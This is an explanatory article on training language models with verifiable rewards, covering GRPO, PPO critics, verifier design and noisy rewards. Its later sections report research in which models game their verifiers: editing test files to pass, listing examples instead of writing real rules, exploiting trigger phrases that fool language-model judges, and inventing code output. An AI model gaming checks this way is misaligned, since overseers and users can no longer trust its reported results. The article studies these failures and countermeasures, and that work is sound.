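# Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards for Language Models: How Group-Relative Methods Work and Where They Are Unstable

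## What training on verifiable rewards involves

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a question, the program grades each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like those that passed more likely. The first work to use this name covered school and competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. *What is RLVR?*, a 2026 online book by Kyars, also includes code, formal proofs, tool use and agent environments.

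### One training step

Suppose a training set contains a competition problem whose answer is 12. The model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, samples 16 responses to it. Each complete response, including its reasoning, is a rollout, and the 16 rollouts form a group. A verifier, here a short program, extracts the final number from each rollout and compares it with 12. If four match, those four receive a reward of 1 and the other twelve receive 0.

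The algorithm then converts rewards into advantages, which express how much better or worse a rollout did than the group average. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one. An optimizer then changes the weights to raise the probability of the tokens in the four correct rollouts and lower that of the tokens in the other twelve, in proportion to the advantages. The slightly altered model answers the next questions, and the cycle repeats for thousands of steps. In a silent group, the rollouts are all right or all wrong, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

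The training set needs only questions and a way to check the answers, so nobody has to write model solutions. However, the training signal is coarse because all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage. An unnecessary step in a correct answer becomes more likely along with the rest of the answer, and correct early steps become less likely if there is a mistake in the last line.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

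A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a question $q$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer $o$ gives the probability of the whole answer, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

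where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ stands for its weights. Training aims to maximize the expected reward, which *Hybrid-LoRA*, a 2026 paper on cheaper post-training, writes as the average of $r(q,o)$ over questions from the dataset and answers from the policy. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) also notes that this reward is typically sparse, because it depends on the final answer.

The verifier is an ordinary program, so the optimizer cannot differentiate through it. The policy gradient gets around this by differentiating only the probabilities. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, a teaching text, derives it from one rule of calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. For a single question,

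$$\nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, r(q,o) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(q,o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the model, so we can estimate it from a batch of rollouts. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, splits the expression into two factors. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in weight space that makes an answer more likely, and the number in front of it determines how far the weights move and whether they move along that direction or against it.

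With raw rewards in front, the estimate is noisy. If every answer earned either 10 or 11 points, each sampled answer would get a strong push upwards, and the useful difference of one point would emerge only after a great many samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, some estimate of the reward to be expected on that question. This leaves the expected gradient alone provided that $b$ does not depend on which answer the model happened to give. The reason is that probabilities always sum to one:

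$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A model with one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of answering correctly, shows how subtracting a baseline from the reward can reduce variance. If right and wrong answers are equally likely, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the gradient estimate from one sample is 0.5 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a right answer and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 for a wrong one, so the average is unchanged and the variance is zero. Real models are more complicated, and OpenAI presents the reduction in variance as an empirical regularity, not as something every baseline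 guarantees.

The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Most reinforcement learning algorithms before group relative policy optimization (GRPO) obtained the baseline from a critic, a second network trained to predict the expected reward from any point in an answer. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which normally uses a critic, for simulated robots and Atari games. For language models, the critic is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO uses no critic and takes the mean reward of the group as the baseline.

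### Importance ratios, KL divergence and entropy

The formula above holds for answers drawn from the current model. Sampling takes time, so implementations often draw a large batch of rollouts and make several updates from it. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts. The importance ratio for each token is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. A token that had probability 0.20 at sampling and has 0.25 now has a ratio of 1.25. Multiplying the advantage by this ratio corrects for the change, though large ratios make the correction unreliable. When Schulman and colleagues ran their algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, it scored 0.82 with a limit on the ratio and −0.39 without one, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

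Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In RLVR, it usually compares the policy $\pi_\theta$ with a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, a frozen copy of the policy from some earlier point, by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{ref})$ over tokens sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two agree. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

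Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are, and it depends only on the policy. For two possible tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it equals $-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. An even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. Entropy falls to 0.33 at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.06 at 0.99 and 0.01. In the last case, 16 samples would most likely all begin with the same token, leaving little variety to compare within the group.

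### The full GRPO objective

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO at the Chinese company DeepSeek. With $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ for a question $q$, where rollout $o_i$ has $\lvert o_i \rvert$ tokens, the algorithm maximizes the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{1}{\lvert o_i\rvert}\sum_t\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_{i,t}\big]-\beta\, D_{i,t}\Big\},$$

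where the expectation runs over questions and over groups sampled from the old policy, and

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{old}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{ref}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{ref}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-1.$$

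| Part | Symbols | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | $\hat A_{i,t}$ | Sets the direction and strength of the update from the rewards in the group |
| Averaging | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{\lvert o_i\rvert}\sum_t$ | Averages over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts |
| Ratio and clip | $\rho_{i,t}$, $\varepsilon$, min | Corrects for updates since sampling and limits how far they can go |
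| KL term | $\beta D_{i,t}$ | Charges the policy for drifting from the reference model |

GRPO inherits the clipped part of the expression from PPO. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the value Schulman and colleagues suggest. For a token with a positive advantage, the expression grows with the ratio until the ratio reaches 1.2, then stays flat, so the token no longer contributes a gradient that would raise its probability. For a token with a negative advantage, the expression is flat when the ratio is below 0.8. The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way, for instance when a token from a correct rollout has become less probable. The unclipped expression then applies, so the optimizer can still correct the change.

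$D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model from a single sampled token. It is never negative, and it equals zero when both models give that token the same probability. PPO can include an entropy bonus, but this form of GRPO has no entropy term in its objective, so it does not control entropy directly.

### Checked answers versus learned preferences

A group-relative algorithm can use a learned reward model instead of a verifier. Shao and colleagues first ran GRPO this way, training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions with 64 rollouts per question. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Learned reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method for making chatbots helpful. In RLHF, developers collect comparisons between answers, train a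 neural network to predict which answer people would prefer, and use the network's score as the reward.

The name RLVR dates from November 2024, when Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published *Tülu 3*, an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, and called its last stage "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards". They kept the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained with PPO, including its critic, on roughly 30,000 prompts: grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, problems from MATH, and instructions with constraints a program can test. As they acknowledged, the idea was not new, since others had already trained models on the results of executing code and on checked answers in mathematics. *Tülu 3* made the method part of a general-purpose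 pipeline.

The reason to prefer a checker to a learned reward model is that a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy under training tends to exploit the approximation's errors, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a case in which the score from its helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. This is good evidence that a learned score can rise while ability falls, although that reward model was built to judge helpfulness, not code. Lambert and colleagues made a closer comparison on GSM8K. Training on verified answers alone did better than adding a reward model's score, and the combined signal gave noisier results across their other evaluations.

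Verifiers, however, work only for some tasks. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness was hard to determine automatically, and it used reward models for open-ended requests. A model can also exploit a verifier, because the program tests only what its author thought to test. Lambert and colleagues, for example, found overoptimization on their constraint-following prompts.

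### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

The run that made the method widely known combined GRPO with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token. DeepSeek skipped the supervised training on worked examples that usually comes before reinforcement learning, hypothesizing that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model would explore. It used a short template to ask the model for reasoning first and then an answer, each between its own tags. The reward was the equally weighted sum of a score for accuracy and a score for following the format. Accuracy was checked by matching answers or, for code, by running test cases.

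| Setting | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| Questions per step | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 16 |
| Training steps | 10,400 |
| Longest answer allowed | 32,768 tokens, then 65,536 from step 8,200 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.001 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 |

These settings give 512 rollouts per step and about 5.3 million over the run. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them at random into 16 mini-batches, so the last mini-batch reached the optimizer after 15 updates had changed the model. The importance ratio therefore had to correct for the difference between the model that generated the rollouts and the model being updated. (When it trained the successor model R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, far above the usual 0.2.) Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with a copy of the latest policy. The run used 512 H800 GPUs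 for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek estimated cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American math competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. These figures are pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, which DeepSeek estimates by averaging over many samples per question. Taking a majority vote among samples raised accuracy to 86.7%. On MATH, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90% over the course of training.

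The model's answers grew longer throughout training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, then spiked after step 8,000. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the higher limit on answer length. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a before-and-after comparison within one run. The model's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, neither of which the reward penalized. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added supervised examples and a reward for keeping to one language.

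### Stalling and degradation

A training run stalls when more steps bring no further gain. It degrades when it loses reward or accuracy that it had already gained, and this is called training collapse if the loss is lasting and the run does not recover by itself. A stalled model is still usable. After degradation, the best version of the model is an earlier checkpoint, which can be recovered only if it was saved.

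Both terms need a stated measure, because one run can improve on one measure and degrade on another. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty in their GSM8K experiments, the models moved further from their starting point and their average score across all evaluations generally dropped, even where their GSM8K score had improved. In one set of runs, however, the model that had moved furthest had the best average. An unchanged score can also be ambiguous. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 93.5% on GSM8K both before and after RLVR, which Lambert and colleagues attributed to the benchmark having little room for improvement. The same model improved on MATH from 62.3% to 63.0%.

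The loss, which practitioners in other kinds of machine learning watch first, does not help distinguish these outcomes. According to OpenAI's teaching text, a policy-gradient loss does not measure performance, even approximately. Its gradient is correct for the policy that sampled the data, but once that policy changes, the loss has no connection to expected reward. An optimizer can therefore steadily lower the loss on a batch while the policy gets worse.

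## Preparing the starting model, the problems and the verifier

### A model that sometimes succeeds

GRPO cannot learn from a problem that the starting model never solves, because every rollout earns the same reward and the group provides no learning signal. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent rollouts contains at least one correct answer with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. For 16 rollouts, this is 81% when the model succeeds one time in ten, 15% at one in a hundred and under 2% at one in a thousand. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested readiness with pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct. On 500 questions from MATH, all six base models tested (models with pretraining but no instruction tuning) produced enough correct answers to provide a signal for reinforcement learning.

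A reward can also stay at zero because the token limit is too low. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) describes a first run on a number puzzle that failed because a 256-token limit cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3. Verma advises checking for truncated answers and failed answer extraction before changing the algorithm.

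If the model really is too weak, the usual remedy is a cold start, which means supervised training on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. A person or a stronger model has to write these solutions, and the trained model also picks up their faults. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which involved cheating by tampering with the task's files. That small share was enough to make several models cheat during later reinforcement learning.

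Easier problems avoid that risk but may teach the model little that it could not already do. Partial credit keeps the hard problems and rewards progress on them, for instance by basing the reward on the share of unit tests that a program passes. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way in *Beyond Binary*, the final model solved fewer Codeforces problems than one trained on an all-or-nothing reward, even though there were fewer silent groups. They attribute this to the number of easy tests. On 53% of the problems in TACO, a programming dataset, more than 90% of the tests were easy for the untrained model, meaning that over 80% of its attempts passed each one. A program could therefore score above the group average by passing a few more easy tests, without making progress on the hard ones.

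Their fix gives test $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\alpha s_j}/\hat N(s_j)$, where $s_j$ is the share of attempts that pass it and $\hat N(s_j)$ estimates how many tests have a similar share. They also keep a separate reward for passing the whole suite. The combination beat their baselines by up to 8.83 points.

### The prompt template

A template is the fixed text placed around each question. Liu and colleagues measured how much it matters before any training, averaging accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

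| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template (reasoning and answer in tags) | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math template (chat format, boxed answer) | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's score falls from 38.2% to 0% when the question is put in DeepSeek's R1 template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar input. Llama and DeepSeek models, by contrast, were more likely to answer the question instead of continuing the text when given the R1 template.

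A template that doesn't suit the model also distorts the apparent gain from training. Suppose someone trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the R1 template and its score rises from 0% to 38%. The untrained model could score as much without the template. Liu and colleagues observed that mismatched templates destroyed ability, which reinforcement learning then rebuilt.

### What earlier training leaves to gain

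Researchers have had difficulty determining how far reinforcement learning can go beyond the starting model, because nobody outside the developers knows what data the model was pretrained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models (100 million parameters) on synthetic word problems needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on problems from different ranges of difficulty.

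On problems of 2 to 10 operations, training raised single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128, regardless of which training problems were used. The models had become more reliable on problems they could already solve. On longer problems, pass@128 improved by up to 42% when the training problems needed 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved, worked less well.

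The model also needed some exposure to a context during pretraining. When simple problems set in a particular context, such as a school instead of a zoo, made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to that context. When they made up 1%, it did, even on problems of 20 operations. Mid-training, a stage of further next-token prediction on data closer to the final tasks, also helped. With the same total computing budget, mid-training plus reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

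The thresholds probably do not transfer to models thousands of times larger. The general dependence on earlier training is more credible, because Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama-3.2-3B, where extra mathematical pretraining raised the level the model could reach through reinforcement learning.

### Choosing problems

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the problems that a model tends to fail on one attempt but solves within $k$ attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves. This costs $k$ rollouts per problem before training begins. (Filtering questions during training is a cheaper relative of the same idea.)

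Besides being the right difficulty, the problems must have checkable answers. The data mix for *DeepSeek-R1* had 26,000 prompts in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and engineering and 15,000 in logic, but no proofs.

Developers now train models on proofs, provided the proofs are formal. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, describes a method that rewards the model's most common answer only if Lean can verify it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with reference answers. But the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match what its author intended. An audit of five Lean benchmarks found 4,833 possible defects, including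 trivially true statements and unprovable ones.

Open-ended tasks are also used, but the check is weaker. A language model judges each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria, which is closer to using a learned reward model than to matching a number. One study in the survey trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge. Among newly credited criteria, the share that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend. Even with the strong judge, though, judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric itself was rewarding the wrong things.

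### Building the verifier

A mathematics verifier first has to find the answer. Taking the last number in the text is unreliable. Verma describes an evaluation in which Qwen3 used all 512 of its allowed tokens on reasoning, so the fallback rule picked up an intermediate number. It is safer to ask for the answer in a LaTeX box and give no credit if the box is missing.

The verifier should then accept equivalent forms of the correct answer, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Libraries for symbolic comparison handle many such cases, but how many depends heavily on their settings. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically identical rewrites.

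*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, simplifies the answers instead of the checker. When the original answer has the form $(a+\sqrt b)/c$, a language model rewrites the question to ask for $a+b+c$. The resulting dataset has 17,000 problems with integer answers, which makes parsing errors rare. However, the conversion loses some information. For example, $(3+\sqrt5)/2$ and $(1+\sqrt5)/4$ both become 10, so a wrong derivation can occasionally earn the reward.

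For code, the verifier runs tests, most of which should be hidden from the model so that it cannot hard-code the expected outputs. Covering enough cases is just as important. An 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. DeepSeek prompted a language model to write generators for large and adversarial inputs, which catch programs that are too slow as well as those that are wrong.

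Many recipes add a reward for format. If correct answers are rare, this can be the only reward the model earns, and Verma shows the format score rising to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. Multiplying the two rewards removes the incentive to optimize format alone, because format is then rewarded only when the answer is right. But it also removes the early help that the format reward was supposed to give. DeepSeek added the two rewards for R1-Zero and did not run into this failure, but its base model could already solve some of the problems.

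A language model can also verify answers that rules handle badly. On 500 MATH problems, according to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. TinyV runs the rules first and uses a small model only when they reject an answer. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points to the trained model's accuracy and made each step take 6% longer, but its developers did not report how many wrong answers it accepts.

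### What each kind of error teaches

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. If the verifier rejects one of the four correct answers in the earlier group of 16 rollouts because of its notation, that rollout's advantage changes from +1.73 to −0.48, and the update makes a correct solution less likely. The model tends to learn to write correct answers in a form that the verifier accepts, because those still receive the reward.

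A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. If one of the twelve wrong rollouts passes, its advantage goes from −0.58 to +1.48. Training then reinforces whatever made the verifier accept it. If that is easier than solving the problem, the reward does little to keep the model solving it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both on sums of decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, adding chosen errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. One version rejected every answer written in English. Training slowed but did not fail. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that the language detector did not classify as English.

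The false positives did more damage. With a perfect verifier, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", it levelled off at 64.3%, and with "python" as the magic word it fell to 0.6%. The difference lay in what came with the word. Answers that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, while "python" led the model to write code and then make up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this by the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger:

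$$C(t)=\frac{1}{\lvert S_t\rvert}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers containing trigger $t$ and $A^*$ is the advantage a perfect verifier would give. Triggers that were common at the start and had a negative $C(t)$ led to collapse. Those with a positive value led to a plateau, while rare triggers with a negative value mostly died out.

The overall error rate did not predict the outcome. A verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer did less harm than one that accepted them on only one side, although the one-sided verifier made fewer errors at first. One-sided errors apparently lead the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

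### Random noise and its correction

Errors unrelated to anything in the answer are easier to analyse. Let $r$ be the true reward, $\tilde r$ the verifier's reward, and FPR and FNR the rates of false positives and false negatives. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r]=\mathrm{FPR}+J\,r,\qquad J=1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}.$$

If a verifier has a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Subtracting the group mean removes the 0.1 they share and leaves a signal $J=0.7$ times its original size. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes from this kind of analysis that training still works, but more slowly, when $J$ is positive, and that more compute cannot make it work when $J$ is zero or negative. The mix of errors also mattered in its code experiments. At $J=0.3$, the final score was 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly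 false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

Models can tolerate a surprising amount of this noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH problems with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, however, which the formula does not predict. (Some Qwen models even improve on purely random rewards, so a rising Qwen score says little about the verifier.)

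Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections for this noise. The backward correction inverts the equation above, replacing $\tilde r$ with $(\tilde r-\mathrm{FPR})/J$. It needs both error rates, and dividing by a small $J$ magnifies the remaining randomness. GRPO's normalization would cancel this shift and rescaling, so the correction must be applied after normalization. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small language model.

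Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives were artificial and depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In a later study, where the wrong reference answers came from the model's own typical mistakes, the correction failed even though it was given the true error rates. Neither correction has been tried on errors that the model can learn to trigger.

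### Models that exploit the verifier

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest training experiment on how models exploit weak verifiers. The model reads descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound, and has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak verifier checks only that the rule gives the right labels for the listed trains, so the model can pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one. A stricter verifier renames all the trains and cars and applies the rule again, so only a rule that doesn't rely on the names still works.

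Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the weak verifier, the weak and strict scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak score kept rising while the strict score stalled, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the strict verifier, there was almost no gap. This is good evidence that the weak verifier caused the gap, though it comes from one model and one kind of puzzle. Released models also produce such lists. For example, GPT-5 nano used them on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks.

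In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the model received one file with a few numbers and a target, and another with the code that checks the solution. It could write an expression that reached the target, or edit either file until the check passed. The training reward depended on that check and on format. A separate check, used only for measurement, compared the expression with the original problem.

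Out of eight models, only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. After the cold start, in which 1.2% of the examples showed cheating, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80 to 90% of rollouts at their peak, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. Cheating also spread to other tasks. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model flagged as cheating rose from 3% to 38%.

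Khalifa and colleagues then tried several countermeasures on that model. All of them brought cheating below 20%, but at very different prices:

| Countermeasure | Honest success |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to change the tests | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Settled near 40% |
| Telling the model to cheat in training, then removing the instruction | Dropped early, partly recovered |
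| Subtracting 0.25 to 0.75 from the reward for cheating | Kept improving |
| Removing cheating examples before the cold start | About 78%, the best result |

With the penalty, a cheating rollout still received more reward than a failed one, but less than an honest solution. In a group with enough honest solutions, its reward therefore falls below the group average, and training makes it less likely. The penalty can only be applied if the cheating is detected. Comparing the files was enough here, but it will seldom be enough for subtler exploits.

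Language models used as verifiers, or judges, can also be exploited. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning. In another study, training judges on known trick phrases cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges 9 to 31% of the time.

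### Testing the verifier before training

Models do not always learn to exploit a weak verifier. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks from the MBPP dataset. Half the runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other half used a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of errors. These errors were ordinary bugs that the tests missed, and they offered no simple trick for the model to learn. A larger model or a longer run might still find a way to exploit the tests.

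Zhang also shows how to find gaps in the tests with little compute. Before training, the audit samples 16 programs per task from the starting model and counts those that pass the original tests but fail the larger set. The ranking of tasks by this count correlated at 0.80 with where wrong programs later earned rewards. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) fuzzes the verifier, feeding it generated inputs to find wrong answers that it accepts. Neither method can reveal every flaw that a policy might exploit after thousands of updates.

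Occasional access to a better verifier during training helps, but only partly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses audits to correct the updates, and this correction reversed the trend in a language model whose reward was rising while its correctness fell. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps was enough to lift the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger, now alongside correct reasoning.

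## Choosing the baseline: why group comparison replaced the learned critic

The training algorithm needs a baseline to compare the verifier's rewards with. The choice between PPO's critic and GRPO's group average determines how much memory and sampling a run needs, and whether different parts of an answer can receive different credit.

### What a critic adds to PPO

Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction of the final reward from the state $s_t$, which consists of the question and the tokens written so far. When rewards are 1 or 0, this amounts to the chance that the answer will turn out correct. The temporal-difference error is the change in this prediction after one more token, plus any reward $r_t$ for that token:

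$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

PPO normally turns these errors into advantages through generalized advantage estimation (GAE). For an answer of $T$ tokens, GAE adds up the errors from token $t$ to the end, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at every token:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The full formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually doesn't. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how heavily the advantage relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate change in the prediction counts. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline.

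Suppose an answer contains a useful step, then a sign error, then a wrong result. For simplicity, each step is one token, and the critic predicts rewards of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.10 before the three steps. The last column assumes a group mean reward of 0.25 and omits division by the standard deviation.

| Step | Critic's prediction before it | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ | Group baseline |
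|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful step | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.03 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sign error | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Wrong result | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

With $\lambda=0$, the useful step gets a positive advantage even though the answer failed. But that credit depends on the accuracy of the critic's next prediction, 0.50. If the critic had predicted 0.10 instead, the step would have received −0.15. A smaller $\lambda$ usually lowers the variance of the advantages and adds bias from the critic's mistakes, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. At $\lambda=1$ those mistakes cause no bias, because $V(s_t)$ does not depend on which token the model picks next.

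### Why a critic is hard to train on long answers

The verifier scores only finished answers, so the critic has to learn from those scores how promising each partial answer was. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that long reasoning makes this harder, because the model often revises what it wrote earlier. An answer with an algebra mistake may still end correctly if the model corrects the mistake 2,000 tokens later.

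Many PPO implementations make this worse by using $\lambda=0.95$, a value that comes from work on simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. When the only reward comes at the end, its weight in the advantage estimate 100 tokens earlier is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, and 1,000 tokens earlier it is practically zero. If the critic's training targets use the same $\lambda$, the critic learns about early tokens almost entirely from its own predictions.

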